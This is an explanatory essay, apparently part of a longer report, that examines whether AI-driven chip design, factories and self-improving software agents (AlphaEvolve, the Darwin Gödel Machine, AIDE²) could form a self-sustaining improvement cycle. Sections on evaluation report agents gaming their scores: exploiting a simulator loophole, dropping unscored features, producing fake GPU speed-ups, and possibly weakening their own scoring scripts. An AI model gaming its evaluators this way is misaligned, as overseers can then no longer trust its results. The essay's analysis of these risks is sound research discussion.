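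Nobody touched the core during the run, but people had spent many months building the loop. In the first version, the agents worked on the core's worst bottlenecks, which barely changed between rounds, so they neglected the rest of the core. Cui and colleagues rewrote the loop to give each of 11 parts a turn. Later, when the number of instructions per clock cycle stopped rising, they changed the objective to total running time. In the scenario, nobody could come back to make these changes. Another program could perhaps have detected the stall and changed the objective, but it would have needed a way to determine which new objective was worthwhile.

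People are more involved in other projects. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), agents wrote and tested all the RTL for a small processor. A human set the goal at every stage, suggested directions such as executing several instructions at once, approved the work and decided when to stop.

### Verification

Verification takes roughly half of the time spent on chip projects, according to the *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a survey of 604 people on such projects by Wilson Research Group and Siemens EDA, which sells design software. AI is already common in verification but rarely runs all of it. Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026) reports that 82.8% of participants use AI in verification beyond trials, but only 9.0% have integrated it broadly. The survey counts older machine-learning methods as AI, so the 82.8% figure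 doesn't show how many participants use agents. The barriers participants named most often were existing tools, poor data and a lack of trust in the results.

The software suppliers want to automate much more. The three largest, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, all announced new agents at an industry conference in July 2026, as Burke reports in *Synopsys, Cadence, and Siemens Take Agentic Chip Design Autonomous at DAC* (2026). Synopsys (2026) described its verification agent as "fully autonomous" and claimed that it delivers checked RTL up to 50 times faster than workflows without the company's own agent technology, though customers were still evaluating the product. In September the company presented a wider platform, Autopilot, which has seven specialised agents and should be generally available by the end of 2026, according to Downing's *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing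 chips autonomously using AI* (2026).

"Autonomous" has a limited meaning here. Synopsys measures its own progress on a scale that reaches autonomous decision-making only at level 5, according to I-Connect007. At level 2 a single agent carries out one step, at level 3 several agents handle complex actions, and at level 4 the system adapts the whole workflow as it learns. In March 2026 Synopsys said it was demonstrating the industry's first level 4 workflow.

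### Layout and tape-out

The most famous attempt to automate chip design with AI concerns layout. In 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* that a program, later named AlphaChip, could arrange the large blocks of a chip in under six hours, with results that matched or beat those of human engineers. The program used reinforcement learning. It placed blocks one at a time, received a score for the finished arrangement, and adjusted itself to make high-scoring placements more likely. Google says it has used the program in several generations of its AI chips.

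In 2023 Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California San Diego tried to reproduce Google's method and found that simulated annealing often did as well or better. Simulated annealing is a much older search method that makes random changes and sometimes accepts a worse arrangement to avoid getting stuck. Google's team replied that the group had not first trained the program on earlier chips and had given it too little computation. *Nature* reviewed Google's paper, did not retract it, and published an addendum in 2024.

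The dispute is about whether AlphaChip is better than other automatic methods. The answer hardly affects the first premise, because a program does the placement either way. If Kahng's group is right, the result slightly supports the scenario, because simulated annealing is close to blind search and contains no general intelligence.

Agents can now take small designs to a finished layout. *Micius-Flash* (2026) describes a language model that turned written requirements into a layout running at 100 MHz, with the final checks a factory would expect. According to Sankaralingam, a system called Design Conductor turned a short requirements document into a tape-out-ready processor core in 12 hours. Both claims come from the developers, and a layout that is ready for tape-out has not yet been made into a chip.

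People nearly always decide whether to send a design to be manufactured, a step called tape-out. Manufacturing is expensive, and a company that orders a faulty chip loses money and time. Even Sankaralingam, who predicts that purely human-driven architecture research will be obsolete within two years, would keep human oversight of tape-out. Reddi, in *Architecture 2.0*, expects that human architects will still set a design's purpose and the standard of evidence, have the power to reject the design, and be responsible for the final decision. A self-sustaining cycle would need a program with a budget and permission to spend it.

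### Who sets the goal and who checks the work

| Case | Who chose the goal | What proposed the changes | What checked them | Manufactured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip (disputed) | Google's engineers | A reinforcement-learning program | Layout tools and engineers | Yes, according to Google |
| Jalapeño (OpenAI's claims) | OpenAI's engineers | OpenAI's models, working with engineers | Tests that included the finished chip | Yes |
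| AMD processors (OpenAI's claims) | OpenAI and AMD | OpenAI's model | Synopsys tools and AMD | AMD has sent some changes for manufacture |
| Frostbite (Architect Labs' claims) | The company's staff | AI agents | A proof checker and simulations | No |
| Redwood (Architect Labs' claims) | Two human architects | An AI system | Tests and proofs that the AI system wrote | No, runs on an FPGA |
| BLOOM | University researchers | AI agents | An isolated evaluator that the researchers built | No, emulated on FPGAs |
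| Sankaralingam's experiment | Human researchers, through their papers | A language model | Another language model | No |

People chose the goal in every case. They also helped design or check every chip that was manufactured, so the most autonomous projects have the least physical evidence to support them.

All of these systems except AlphaChip rely on large language models, which are trained on textbooks, research papers and code that people wrote. The systems use what the models learned to select what to try next, which makes the process guided search. Sankaralingam says this explicitly, contrasting the idea factory with genetic algorithms and other methods that sample designs and score them.

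The scenario requires the improvement cycle to run before general intelligence exists. A model that can read the literature, invent a mechanism, write the code and find its own mistakes already has some of the breadth that general intelligence requires. As such models take over more of chip design, the cycle needs fewer people but becomes a weaker example of a cycle without general intelligence. A program like AlphaChip avoids this problem because it can only place blocks, but that also means it automates only one step of chip design.

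A defender of the scenario could argue that chip design may need much less than general intelligence. Perhaps today's models could keep designing chips indefinitely without further training, even if they remained unable to do many other jobs. But OpenAI's tests suggest that better designs come partly from better models, and people still direct the training of those models. Goldie and Mirhoseini have since founded Ricursive Intelligence, a company whose stated aim is to close this loop, so that AI designs better chips and the chips are used to train better AI. If the company succeeded, the loop might well lead to general intelligence, but it would do so by improving a guided designer rather than through a separate blind search.

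### Whether machines can do the checking

A cycle that produces thousands of changes needs a way to reject the bad ones. How much of this checking machines can do depends on what they have to check.

Software can prove mathematically that a rewritten circuit behaves exactly like the old one, even if no person understands the rewrite. OpenAI's model used Synopsys tools to verify each change to a block in this way. The ability to check changes this way may be why the modest AMD improvements are already on their way to a factory while the more radical designs are not.

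A new architecture has no old circuit to match, so the designer has to check the new circuit against a specification. Frostbite's formal specification automated much of this checking and expanded into more than 800,000 lines of code for the proof checker, covering 31 hardware blocks. But a proof only establishes that the circuit meets the specification, so if the specification leaves out something the chip needs, the circuit can pass every proof without it.

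Speed and power are harder, because they can only be estimated before manufacture. Frostbite's fast model initially misestimated power by up to almost 250%, until an automated loop adjusted it to within 5% of the circuit design. This shows that a machine can correct its own evaluator when it has something more accurate to compare it with, which in this case was another simulation. The planned clock speed also fell from 800 MHz after early synthesis to 500 MHz in the final layout, so a loop that used the earlier number would have overestimated the speed by 60%. *What the Architect Owns* similarly warns that a quick estimate of average power cannot replace the evidence required for a final commitment.

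Accurate checks also take a lot of computation. Software that simulates RTL runs only thousands of instructions per second. At 10,000 per second, the 30 trillion instructions in BLOOM's final test would take about 95 years. The loop therefore scored each design on 128 short samples totaling about four billion instructions. The researchers ran the full test only at the end, on much faster FPGAs. Better computers would help, as the former Intel engineer Jed argued in 2008.

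The more serious problem is that a search optimises whatever the evaluator measures. The agents that designed Frostbite made it 6.02 times as efficient as the comparison core on the programs they tuned for and 3.83 times as efficient on the others. Some of this gap may be chance, since results vary so much between programs, but one would expect a gap in this direction. In OpenAI's tests, the models could gain speed by leaving out features that didn't affect the score. This is harmless in a test, but a self-sustaining cycle might lose features, such as performance counters, that the next generation of designers needs to find bottlenecks.

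Agents can also exploit errors in the evaluator. According to ScienceToStartup's summary of work on ArchAgent, an AI system that designs control policies for processors, the agents found and used a loophole in a popular simulator. Its developers had built it for human users who act in good faith. A person who noticed an impossible design getting a high score would report the bug, but an optimiser keeps the design. Cui and colleagues guarded against this by running their evaluator where the agents could neither see nor change it. This prevents tampering, but it can't correct errors in how a simulator models physics.

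Sankaralingam accepts that simulated gains often shrink in manufactured chips, and proposes putting chips into use, measuring how they perform, correcting the models and repeating. Real chips give more reliable scores than simulations, but a search can still exploit their quirks, as happened when Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a single chip in the 1990s. Correcting the models this way is also slow, because each new data point requires a manufactured chip.

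### What happens when the chips come back

Current methods of checking chip designs miss many flaws. A project has first-silicon success when the first chips from the factory are good enough to go into production without a corrected version. Siemens EDA reports that only 5% of survey respondents working on custom chips had this success in 2026, down from 14.4% in 2024. The 2026 survey included 320 such respondents, so about 16 reported success if all of them answered the question.

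The rate was falling before that. Flaherty's *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success* puts it at 32% in 2020 and 24% in 2022. The survey changed how it recruited participants from 2024 onwards, so comparing 2024 with 2026 is safer than comparing either with earlier years. Even the fall between 2024 and 2026 could partly reflect who took part, since many participants in 2026 worked on processors and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to get right. Siemens also sells verification tools, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

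Harry Foster, chief scientist for verification at Siemens EDA, says the data don't support any single explanation, whether a shortage of engineers, bad methods, tight schedules or too little automation. He thinks chips are now complex in a different way, because they combine many processors with software, security functions and power management that all affect one another. According to Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a product can fail when its parts interact under real conditions, even if every block is correct and every formal check passes.

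Most teams now use AI, but that doesn't show that AI caused the decline, since they might have done even worse without it. The figures are still evidence against the idea that a loop can rely on its simulations and send the best-scoring design to the factory. Experienced human teams usually need more than one attempt, even with software that already automates much of the checking.

A self-sustaining cycle might have an easier task, because it wouldn't need to support thousands of customers' programs. It could use simple chips that repeat one small circuit many times, and accept some faulty copies. Its chips would still need firmware, stable power and correct timing, which are among the sources of trouble in the survey. When a chip failed, a machine would have to test the physical chip, find the cause and change the design, then wait for the factory again.

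## Factories, equipment and physical limits

In a hardware cycle, a new chip design makes nothing faster until a factory has made the chips and they are running in a data centre. Making and installing them takes months, depends on equipment from hundreds of companies and still needs people.

### From tape-out to the data centre

After tape-out, a mask maker turns the layout into a set of masks, plates that each carry the pattern for one layer of the chip. The chip factory, or fab, starts with a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. A machine coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film and then, in a step called lithography, uses light and a mask to print the pattern in the film. Other machines then etch away whatever the film no longer covers, add new material, or implant atoms that change how the silicon conducts. The fab repeats these steps for every layer.

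Processing a wafer takes about 12 weeks on average and can require up to 1,400 steps, according to the trade site EMSNow. Another company or department then cuts the wafer into chips, mounts them in packages with electrical connections and tests them. Final assembly and testing take four to eight weeks, according to the trade association ECIA. A customer may wait up to 26 weeks for a finished chip, and then technicians have to install it in a server and connect power, cooling and networking.

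These times are longer than physics requires because wafers queue for machines. With 1,400 steps in 12 weeks, each step takes about an hour and a half on average, including the wait. In the simplest model of a queue, the total time at a machine is the processing time divided by the share of time the machine is idle. A wafer therefore spends ten times the processing time at a machine that is busy 90% of the time, but only twice the processing time at one that is busy half the time. Running the fab at half capacity could speed up an improvement cycle by delivering each chip sooner, but the very expensive equipment would make fewer chips.

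In a modern fab, machines do most of the processing and carry wafers between tools. People build the fab, install and repair the tools, work out why a batch has failed, and adjust the process. According to Intel's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works*, a typical fab has 1,200 multimillion-dollar tools, costs about $10 billion, and takes 6,000 construction workers three to five years to build.

Factories have long been able to run with very few people, but still more than self-sustaining improvement would allow. Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe a plant that the Japanese company Fanuc planned to open in 1980, in which robots would make other robots. It was supposed to be the first "unmanned" factory in the machinery industry, though it would have 100 supervisory staff. Fanuc expected to need 200 people after five years of expansion, less than a tenth of the workforce of an ordinary machine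 factory with the same output.

The remaining jobs are hard to automate because they vary. A wafer-handling robot repeats the same few movements millions of times, whereas a repair technician may face a fault that nobody has seen before. In this scenario, no generally intelligent machine exists to do the technician's job. Engineers could perhaps build every tool from standard modules, so that a simple robot could replace a whole module without knowing what had gone wrong, but something would still have to make the spare modules.

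### What a one-week design cycle would change

Suppose a chip takes 78 weeks to design and 26 weeks to make, and AI tools then cut the design time to one week. Design becomes 78 times as fast, but the whole cycle falls only from 104 weeks to 27, which makes it 3.9 times as fast. Even if the tools designed the chip in a second, the cycle would still take 26 weeks, a fourfold speed-up. If manufacturing took 18 weeks instead (12 for the wafers and six for assembly and test), cutting design to one week would shorten the cycle from 96 weeks to 19, a slightly larger speed-up of about fivefold.

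Other delays reduce the gain. A faulty chip means another wait for the factory, and a design that depends on a new manufacturing process may also need a new factory.

| What the cycle waits for | Weeks with 18-month design | Weeks with one-week design | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and one round of manufacturing | 104 | 27 | 3.9 times |
| The same, with a second round to correct a fault | 130 | 53 | 2.5 times |
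| Design, a new fab that takes four years, and one round | 312 | 235 | 1.3 times |

(The second row allows no time for finding and correcting the fault. The third assumes that construction starts only when the design is finished, so an earlier start would save some of the wait.)

While waiting for chips to be made, the designers could send a new design to the factory every week, so that 26 were in production at any time. But each new design could draw only on measurements from chips designed about half a year earlier.

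A fourfold speed-up could still matter a great deal, because ten years has room for 19 cycles of 27 weeks but only five of 104 weeks. If every generation doubled performance, five generations would give a 32-fold gain and 19 would give more than 500,000-fold. However, past doublings depended heavily on new manufacturing processes, which a new design made in the same factory would lack. If each generation instead gained 14%, the best result OpenAI reported for parts of AMD's processor, 19 generations would give a 12-fold gain. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that computation per dollar improves about 1.5-fold a year over the long run, which comes to 58-fold in ten years. So a very fast design loop with an unchanging factory could well do worse than the semiconductor industry has done with human designers and better factories.

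### Machines that build machines

To keep improving its factories, the cycle would have to make the machines that make chips, and the machines that make those. The mathematician John von Neumann worked on a general version of this problem from the 1940s. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) describes his simplest answer, the kinematic machine, which sits in a "sea" of spare parts and follows instructions on a memory tape. The machine picks up parts one at a time and throws them back until it finds the one specified on the tape. It then finds the next part in the same way and joins the two. When it has built a complete duplicate of itself, it copies its tape onto the duplicate's blank tape and switches the duplicate on.

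Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine reads a tape to build a new body, then copies the tape without interpreting it, so the tape never has to describe itself. This answers an old objection that a machine built from its own description would need a description that includes the description, which must include another one, and so on without end.

Von Neumann's model shows that self-reproduction is logically possible, but it leaves out most of what self-sustaining improvement needs. The machine is supplied with parts that are already fairly complicated. Von Neumann noticed that choosing complicated enough parts would make the problem trivial. The NASA team's example was a robot that "reproduces" by inserting a fuse into another robot that is otherwise finished. The duplicate is also no better than the original, and von Neumann said little about whether a line of such machines could improve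 from one generation to the next.

In 1980 a NASA summer study designed a 100-ton "seed" factory for the Moon that would make parts from lunar soil instead of just assembling ready-made ones. Robots would dig up the soil, a chemical plant would extract the elements, and other sections would make parts and assemble them into machines, including those needed to expand the factory. If a seed could produce its own mass in a year, the factory would grow to the equivalent of 512 seeds after ten years, including one year for setup.

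The team mainly asked whether the factory could achieve closure in matter, energy and information. Matter closure means that the factory can process materials in every way its own construction requires. Energy and information closure mean that it has enough energy in the right form and enough information to control the whole process. Each can fail in several ways. For example, a factory might be unable to make a certain bearing at all, or might produce it too slowly or in too small a quantity.

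To reach closure, the engineers list everything the factory needs, compare the list with everything it can make, and add a machine to fill each gap. But each new machine has parts of its own, and some of those may create new gaps. According to NASA, this process ends if making each part requires on average less than one new part. If it requires one or more, the list grows for ever. For example, suppose a design starts with 1,000 parts and each requires on average half a new part. The engineers add 500 parts, then 250, then 125, and the total approaches 2,000. If each requires 0.9 of a new part, the total approaches 10,000, and at 0.99 it approaches 100,000. So a small change in how much machinery the parts share can make the smallest closed factory ten times as big.

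The list probably ends somewhere, because one lathe can make shafts for hundreds of different machines, including other lathes, so later additions need fewer new tools. All existing machines together also contain a finite number of kinds of part, made by a finite number of operations. But this only shows that a closed set exists. It might be as large as all of world industry, and the NASA team said that nobody knew the minimum size.

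### Why the last few per cent are the hardest

According to early studies of manufacturing in space, a factory could supply 90–96% of what it needed in certain applications. Engineers call the remainder "vitamin parts", because the human body likewise makes nearly all of its own components but can't make vitamin C. Typical vitamin parts are microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments.

Even a small share of imported material soon adds up when a factory is growing. Suppose 4% of the lunar factory's mass has to come from Earth. The first 100-ton copy needs four tons of imports. Once 512 seeds are each making a copy a year, they need about 2,000 tons a year, and the amount doubles every year after that, so the suppliers on Earth would have to grow as fast as the factory.

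The final few per cent also include the parts that need the most machinery, because designers start with heavy, easily made parts such as frames and panels and leave the difficult ones until last. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, quote the observation that it takes many tons of equipment to make a few ounces of microchips, which is why chips usually top the list of vitamin parts, those a factory has to import. They estimate that a chipmaking machine might weigh 35,000 times as much as the chips inside it. Adding chips to a factory that is 96% closed by weight could therefore mean adding more equipment than the factory already has. That equipment needs lenses, lasers, vacuum pumps and very pure chemicals, which the factory would also have to make or import.

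The semiconductor industry deals with this through specialisation. *The Semiconductor Ecosystem* (Blank, 2022) divides the industry into seven types of company, comprising hundreds of interdependent firms. Fabs use these firms' designs, materials and equipment to make chips.

None of this matters much for a lunar factory at first, because chips are light and cheap to send. The engineer Alex Ellery, who is developing self-replicating machines for the Moon, also expects that Earth may initially supply the electronics, motors and sensors, according to Space Settlement Progress' *Self-replicating “living” machines for lunar settlement*. But the cycle considered here is meant to make better computers, so it would have to begin by making the parts that designers of self-replicating factories usually import.

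Freitas and Merkle argue that full closure is nevertheless possible and that parts of it already exist. Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit brought in iron ore, coal and rubber from the company's own mines and plantations and made almost every part of its cars. Together, the factories of the United States can evidently produce more factories. As for information, computer viruses already copy themselves without human help.

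None of these examples covers the whole problem. River Rouge made cars, which can't build another factory. American factories are a much better example as far as matter and energy are concerned, but people run and repair them. Freitas and Merkle reply that a system which produces all its own machinery counts as self-replicating whether people or computers control it. That is a reasonable definition for an engineer, but it leaves open the first premise, which is about what happens when the people go. A computer virus copies itself without human direction, but it runs on computers that people make, power and repair.

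The argument establishes that no law of nature forbids a closed industrial system. But nobody has shown that such a system can run without people or general intelligence, and the variety of repair and construction work is a reason to doubt that it can.

### Forethought's three loops

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), of the Oxford research institute Forethought, are more optimistic about speed. Their paper, *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, separates three feedback loops, in which AI improves AI software, improves chip technology, or increases the number of chips that factories produce. For each loop, they estimate how far "effective compute" (the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it) could grow before it reached physical limits.

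| Loop | Main source of delay | Estimated room for growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Training new models | About 10^13-fold |
| Chip technology | Turning better technology into chips | About 10^6-fold |
| Chip production | Building new fabs | About 10^5-fold, and another 10^9-fold by capturing all the Sun's energy |

They expect machines to take over the software loop first and chip production last. They think progress would more likely than not accelerate if AI fully automated software alone, or software and chip technology together. If AI also automated chip production, they think progress would very likely accelerate eventually. That acceleration would start more gradually than one driven by software alone, but could become very fast.

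The historical returns on chip research support them. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, investment in semiconductors rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2011, while the computing power of a chip rose a million-fold. That is about four doublings of investment and 20 doublings of performance, so the returns parameter r was about 4.8, well above the 1 that acceleration requires. (80,000 Hours describes this as a fivefold gain for each doubling of investment, but on these figures it was nearly five doublings, or about 27-fold.)

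The figure probably overstates the returns to chip research, because the industry also benefited from progress in optics, chemistry and software that others funded. Even so, those outside contributions would have to be very large to bring r below 1. Low returns look like a smaller problem for the hardware cycle than closure and delay.

Sceptics concentrate on the delays in physical work. An AI system can think faster on a faster computer, but concrete still takes time to set, a wafer has to go through every manufacturing step, and engineers find out how long a part lasts partly by running it. A fab also needs much more than chips, and a designer working from incomplete information will make expensive mistakes. If each hardware improvement takes years, the rest of the world has time to improve as well.

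Davidson and his co-authors had described the delay in the chip-technology loop as months, but they agreed with a commenter that improvements to lithography machines probably take longer, because they often need new fabs. They also argue more broadly that the delays can shrink. Current construction times depend on the number of workers, their tools and how much a company is willing to pay for speed, all of which would change if AI and robots made labour abundant.

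80,000 Hours, which draws on Forethought's work, argues that the ultimate limit is the shortest possible time to build a complete production loop of solar panels, fabs and robots. Nobody knows how short that is, but a fruit fly can reproduce its brain and body in about a week. But the fly shows only that complicated self-reproducing systems can be fast. It grows by molecular chemistry, using food that other organisms have made, and no one knows how to make a factory that works the same way.

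The reply to the sceptics is fairly convincing about the long run, since an economy with billions of capable robots could surely build a fab in less than four years. But Forethought's argument assumes AI systems that can already do the work of human researchers and engineers, so it follows Good's order. In the loop-first scenario, the cycle has to shorten its delays with the same limited automation that causes them.

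### How much better chips can get

Even a fully closed cycle would eventually run into limits on energy. The most general one comes from the physicist Rolf Landauer, who showed that erasing information has a minimum cost in heat. Consider an AND gate, which takes two bits and outputs 1 only if both are 1. When the output is 0, the inputs might have been 00, 01 or 10, and the gate has lost the information about which. Landauer's bound for erasing one bit is:

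E ≥ k · T · ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and T is the temperature in kelvin. At 300 K, roughly room temperature, the bound is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules.

Existing chips are far from this limit. NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip that went on sale in 2022, performs about 1.4 × 10^12 16-bit operations per joule, so each operation uses around 250 million times the energy needed to erase one bit. Only part of that gap can close, because each operation switches many transistors, and each transistor needs extra energy to keep random heat from flipping its value.

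*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how energy-efficient processors can become using CMOS, the type of circuit in nearly all of them today. Switching a transistor reliably would take at least 3 × 10^−20 to 10^−18 joules, roughly 10 to 350 times Landauer's bound, the theoretical minimum for erasing one bit. One 4-bit operation would take between 30 and 3,000 switches. The paper then adds the energy for charging the wires between transistors, which probably accounts for most of the power that chips use to switch. This energy rises with the length of the wires and the square of the voltage, so halving the voltage cuts it to a quarter. However, if the voltage is too low, it is hard to tell a transistor that is on from one that is off.

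When they combine these ranges, their central estimate is that the best possible CMOS chip would be about 200 times as efficient as the H100. One standard deviation is a factor of about five in either direction, or 40-fold to 1,000-fold. The efficiency of graphics processors has doubled about every 2.7 years, and at that rate a 200-fold gain would take about 21 years from the H100. A cycle that improved chips four times as fast would achieve the same gain in about five years.

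This is far less than the million-fold improvement in chip technology that Davidson and his co-authors consider possible, also measured by energy efficiency. Both estimates can be right, because Ho and colleagues count only irreversible CMOS circuits that work much like today's. But the remaining factor of 5,000 would have to come from a different kind of hardware, and a cycle that runs without people would have to include discovering that hardware and learning to manufacture it.

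One candidate is reversible computing. A reversible circuit keeps enough information to recover its inputs from its outputs, so it erases nothing and Landauer's bound doesn't apply. According to *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016), such computations have no known fundamental energy limit in classical physics. In 2012, a processor design called Piledriver used a related idea, recycling some of the energy in its clock signal, and cut energy use by 24%. Piledriver was otherwise an ordinary processor, whereas a fully reversible computer would need very different circuits. Ho and colleagues describe the techniques as very hard to apply to digital CMOS. *Energy Efficient Computing Systems* (2020) reports that researchers have also built magnetic logic devices that operate near Landauer's bound, but making a processor from such devices would take much more work.

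Energy limits how cheap computation can become, even if factories cost nothing to run. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and the electricity to run it for five years at about $3,000. If chips were free but no more efficient, computation would be only 11 times cheaper. If they were also 200 times as efficient, the electricity would cost about $15, and the same money would buy roughly 2,200 times as much computation as in 2023. If computation per dollar kept growing at its long-run trend of 1.5-fold a year, it would reach that level in about 19 years. Giving the search more computation than this without a new kind of hardware would require cheaper energy or more spending on power stations and the chips to use their output.

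## Software that improves software

The owner of a better program can copy it to every machine in a data centre within hours, without manufacturing anything. A cycle of software improvement would therefore avoid most of the delays that slow a hardware cycle.

AI systems already improve a great deal of software, including the software that people use to build AI, but this can happen without a self-sustaining cycle. Suppose an agent tunes the code that trains a small image classifier, and the classifier then trains twice as fast. The agent is no better at tuning code than it was before, so this improvement doesn't help it make the next one. There is a cycle only if an improved system can make the next improvement faster, or make a larger one, than its predecessor could.

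Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, split this condition into two parts. What a system keeps from earlier improvements has to make its next revision better, and the component that makes the revisions has to use what it has gained to help produce its own next improvement. Their review of robots that learn from experience found improved behaviour and learning procedures, but no study that isolated a gain due to recursion.

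One way to isolate such a gain is to give the old and new improvers the same program to work on and the same budget. If the old one improves the program by 5% and the new one by 8%, improvement has fed back into the process of improving. If both improve it by 5%, there has been no such feedback, however good the new one is at other things.

### Evolving code with a language model

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is an evolutionary algorithm in which a language model makes the mutations. A user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes code that scores each version. AlphaEvolve gives one of Google's Gemini models some of the best programs so far and prompts it for a change. AlphaEvolve then runs and scores the changed program, and keeps it for later rounds if the score is good.

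Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve improved three parts of Google's infrastructure. A new rule for assigning jobs to machines frees an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide. A new matrix-multiplication routine runs 23% faster than the old one, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit, and Google accepted the change for one of its AI chips.

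This forms a loop, since AlphaEvolve gets its ideas from Gemini and has reduced the computing needed to train later Gemini models. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) counts it among the systems whose discoveries feed back into AI development. But the loop is weak. If every round cut training time by 1%, halving it would take 69 rounds. The reported figures also measure savings in computing, not whether later versions of AlphaEvolve find improvements faster than earlier ones.

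AlphaEvolve selects programs as evolution does, but its search is guided, because a language model makes the proposals.

### An agent that rewrites its own code

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are almost never practical, so the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) replaces them with tests.

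*From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) describes a system that starts with a simple coding agent, made up of a language model and a harness. The harness is the code that controls what the model reads, which tools it can use and when it stops. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and edits its own code to add it. If the resulting child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive and may become a parent.

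After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which agents must fix real faults in open-source software. The first agent solved 20%. The language model was the same throughout, so the whole gain came from the harness. Later agents could, for example, view a few lines of a file instead of all of it, detect an empty fix and try again, or write several fixes and choose the best.

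The developers also ran weaker versions of the system, which come close to the test of a real cycle:

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot (50 tasks in several programming languages) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% | 14% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |
| Improver stays fixed | 39% | 28% |
| Parents chosen greedily by score | 39.7% | 30% |
| No archive of earlier agents | 23% | 14% |

SWE-bench performance rose by 19 points even with a fixed improver. The full system gained 11 more, which suggests that agents that are better at coding are also better at rewriting coding agents. In the full system, 51.3% of child agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% with the fixed improver. But long runs like these can differ a lot by chance, so the 11-point gap would be more convincing if it appeared in many repeated runs.

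Skills transferred unevenly between the tests. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on the full Polyglot test, close to the 30.7% scored by the agent that had evolved on Polyglot. The Polyglot agent raised the SWE-bench score only from 20% to 24.5%. The agents also could not change the archive, the way the system chose parents, or the tests. People had written all of these parts, which determined what counted as better.

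The search is guided, because each parent diagnoses its own failures before proposing a change. But a good diagnosis didn't guarantee a good result. Two agents tried to add more precise editing, and one scored 23.3% while the other scored 40.5%, so improvement also depended on selecting the better agents.

### Experiments overnight

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, in which an AI agent edits the code that trains a small language model and runs the training. The agent keeps the edit if the model's score on a fixed metric improves. Then it tries another edit. If each run takes five minutes, the agent can test 96 changes in eight hours without supervision.

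Autoresearch is also a guided search. It automates experiments, but the agent running them is the same at the end of the night, so there is no cycle of self-improvement. Someone could create one by using the agent's discoveries to train its successor, provided that techniques that help a small model also help one thousands of times larger.

### AIDE² and the ignition test

The company Weco AI has tried to test the cycle directly. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system with two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent gets existing code, a score to improve and a fixed budget in dollars. It writes version after version until the money runs out, then submits one of them. In the outer loop, another agent reads the research agent's own code and past grades, then rewrites that code.

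The research agent sees a public score while it works, but its grade comes from private data it never sees. The grade is an average over tasks in three areas: training machine-learning models, solving optimisation puzzles like those in programming contests, and improving the harnesses of other agents. Every version has the same budget, so a higher grade means the agent spent its money better.

Over eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, seven of which together raised the best score from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own commercial agent, which people had developed over two years, scored 0.749. The final agent matched or beat the commercial one on four benchmarks not used in the selection. Two further runs of the same procedure accepted only two and four rewrites, so luck may partly explain the seven accepted in this run.

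Much of the improvement was in how the agent used its budget. The first version always worked on its best solution so far. The final version kept several strategies going, favoured those that had worked well, and every five steps tried a different strategy on the best solution. It also read a short summary of its past attempts instead of the full history, which made its prompts up to about 50 times shorter and so cheaper.

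The final agent also cheated less, although nobody had selected for this. In a separate test with 38 cases, agents had to speed up small routines for graphics processors. The first agent produced speed-ups that disappeared in real use in 55% of cases, the final agent in 32% and the commercial agent in 39%. One accepted rewrite repaired a scoring script that crashed whenever any test failed, but an agent that can repair its own scoring script could presumably also weaken it.

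Still, the eight-day run doesn't pass the test of a cycle, because Weco's commercial agent drove the outer loop throughout and the improved agents never did any of the rewriting. Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran what they call an ignition test. The best agent from the first 50 steps drove the outer loop in three new runs, and the commercial agent drove it in three others. All six runs started from the same research agent and lasted 50 steps.

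The discovered agent's runs ended with an average best grade of 0.780, and the commercial agent's with 0.782. The discovered agent seemed to reach that level sooner, after roughly 20 steps instead of 40, but three runs each are too few to tell. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive and say that a decisive test would cost too much.

This gives some support to the first premise in its weaker form. A machine-written agent took over as improver and kept finding improvements, with no obvious loss compared with the human-designed one. But the result gives no evidence that improvement speeds up further improvement. Claude Opus 4.7, the language model that AIDE² could not alter, supplied the ideas in both the original outer loop and the machine-written one, so the search was guided throughout.

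The developers can read all of the final agent's code, but they don't know which parts make it good. One rule was meant to stop the agent from choosing a solution that had scored well by luck, but it never changed a choice. If people can lose track of how a small program works after seven accepted rewrites, a much longer process could easily produce something they don't understand.

### Who decides what counts as better

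Like most systems in the field, AIDE² and the Darwin Gödel Machine rely on a score that people set up in advance. Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,250 papers on self-improving AI from 2024 to 2026 and found that nearly all study "bounded self-refinement", in which a system improves against a fixed outside evaluator. Usually the scoring is automatic, while people audit the results and decide what to deploy. Very few systems run without human review, and even fewer also revise their own standard of success.

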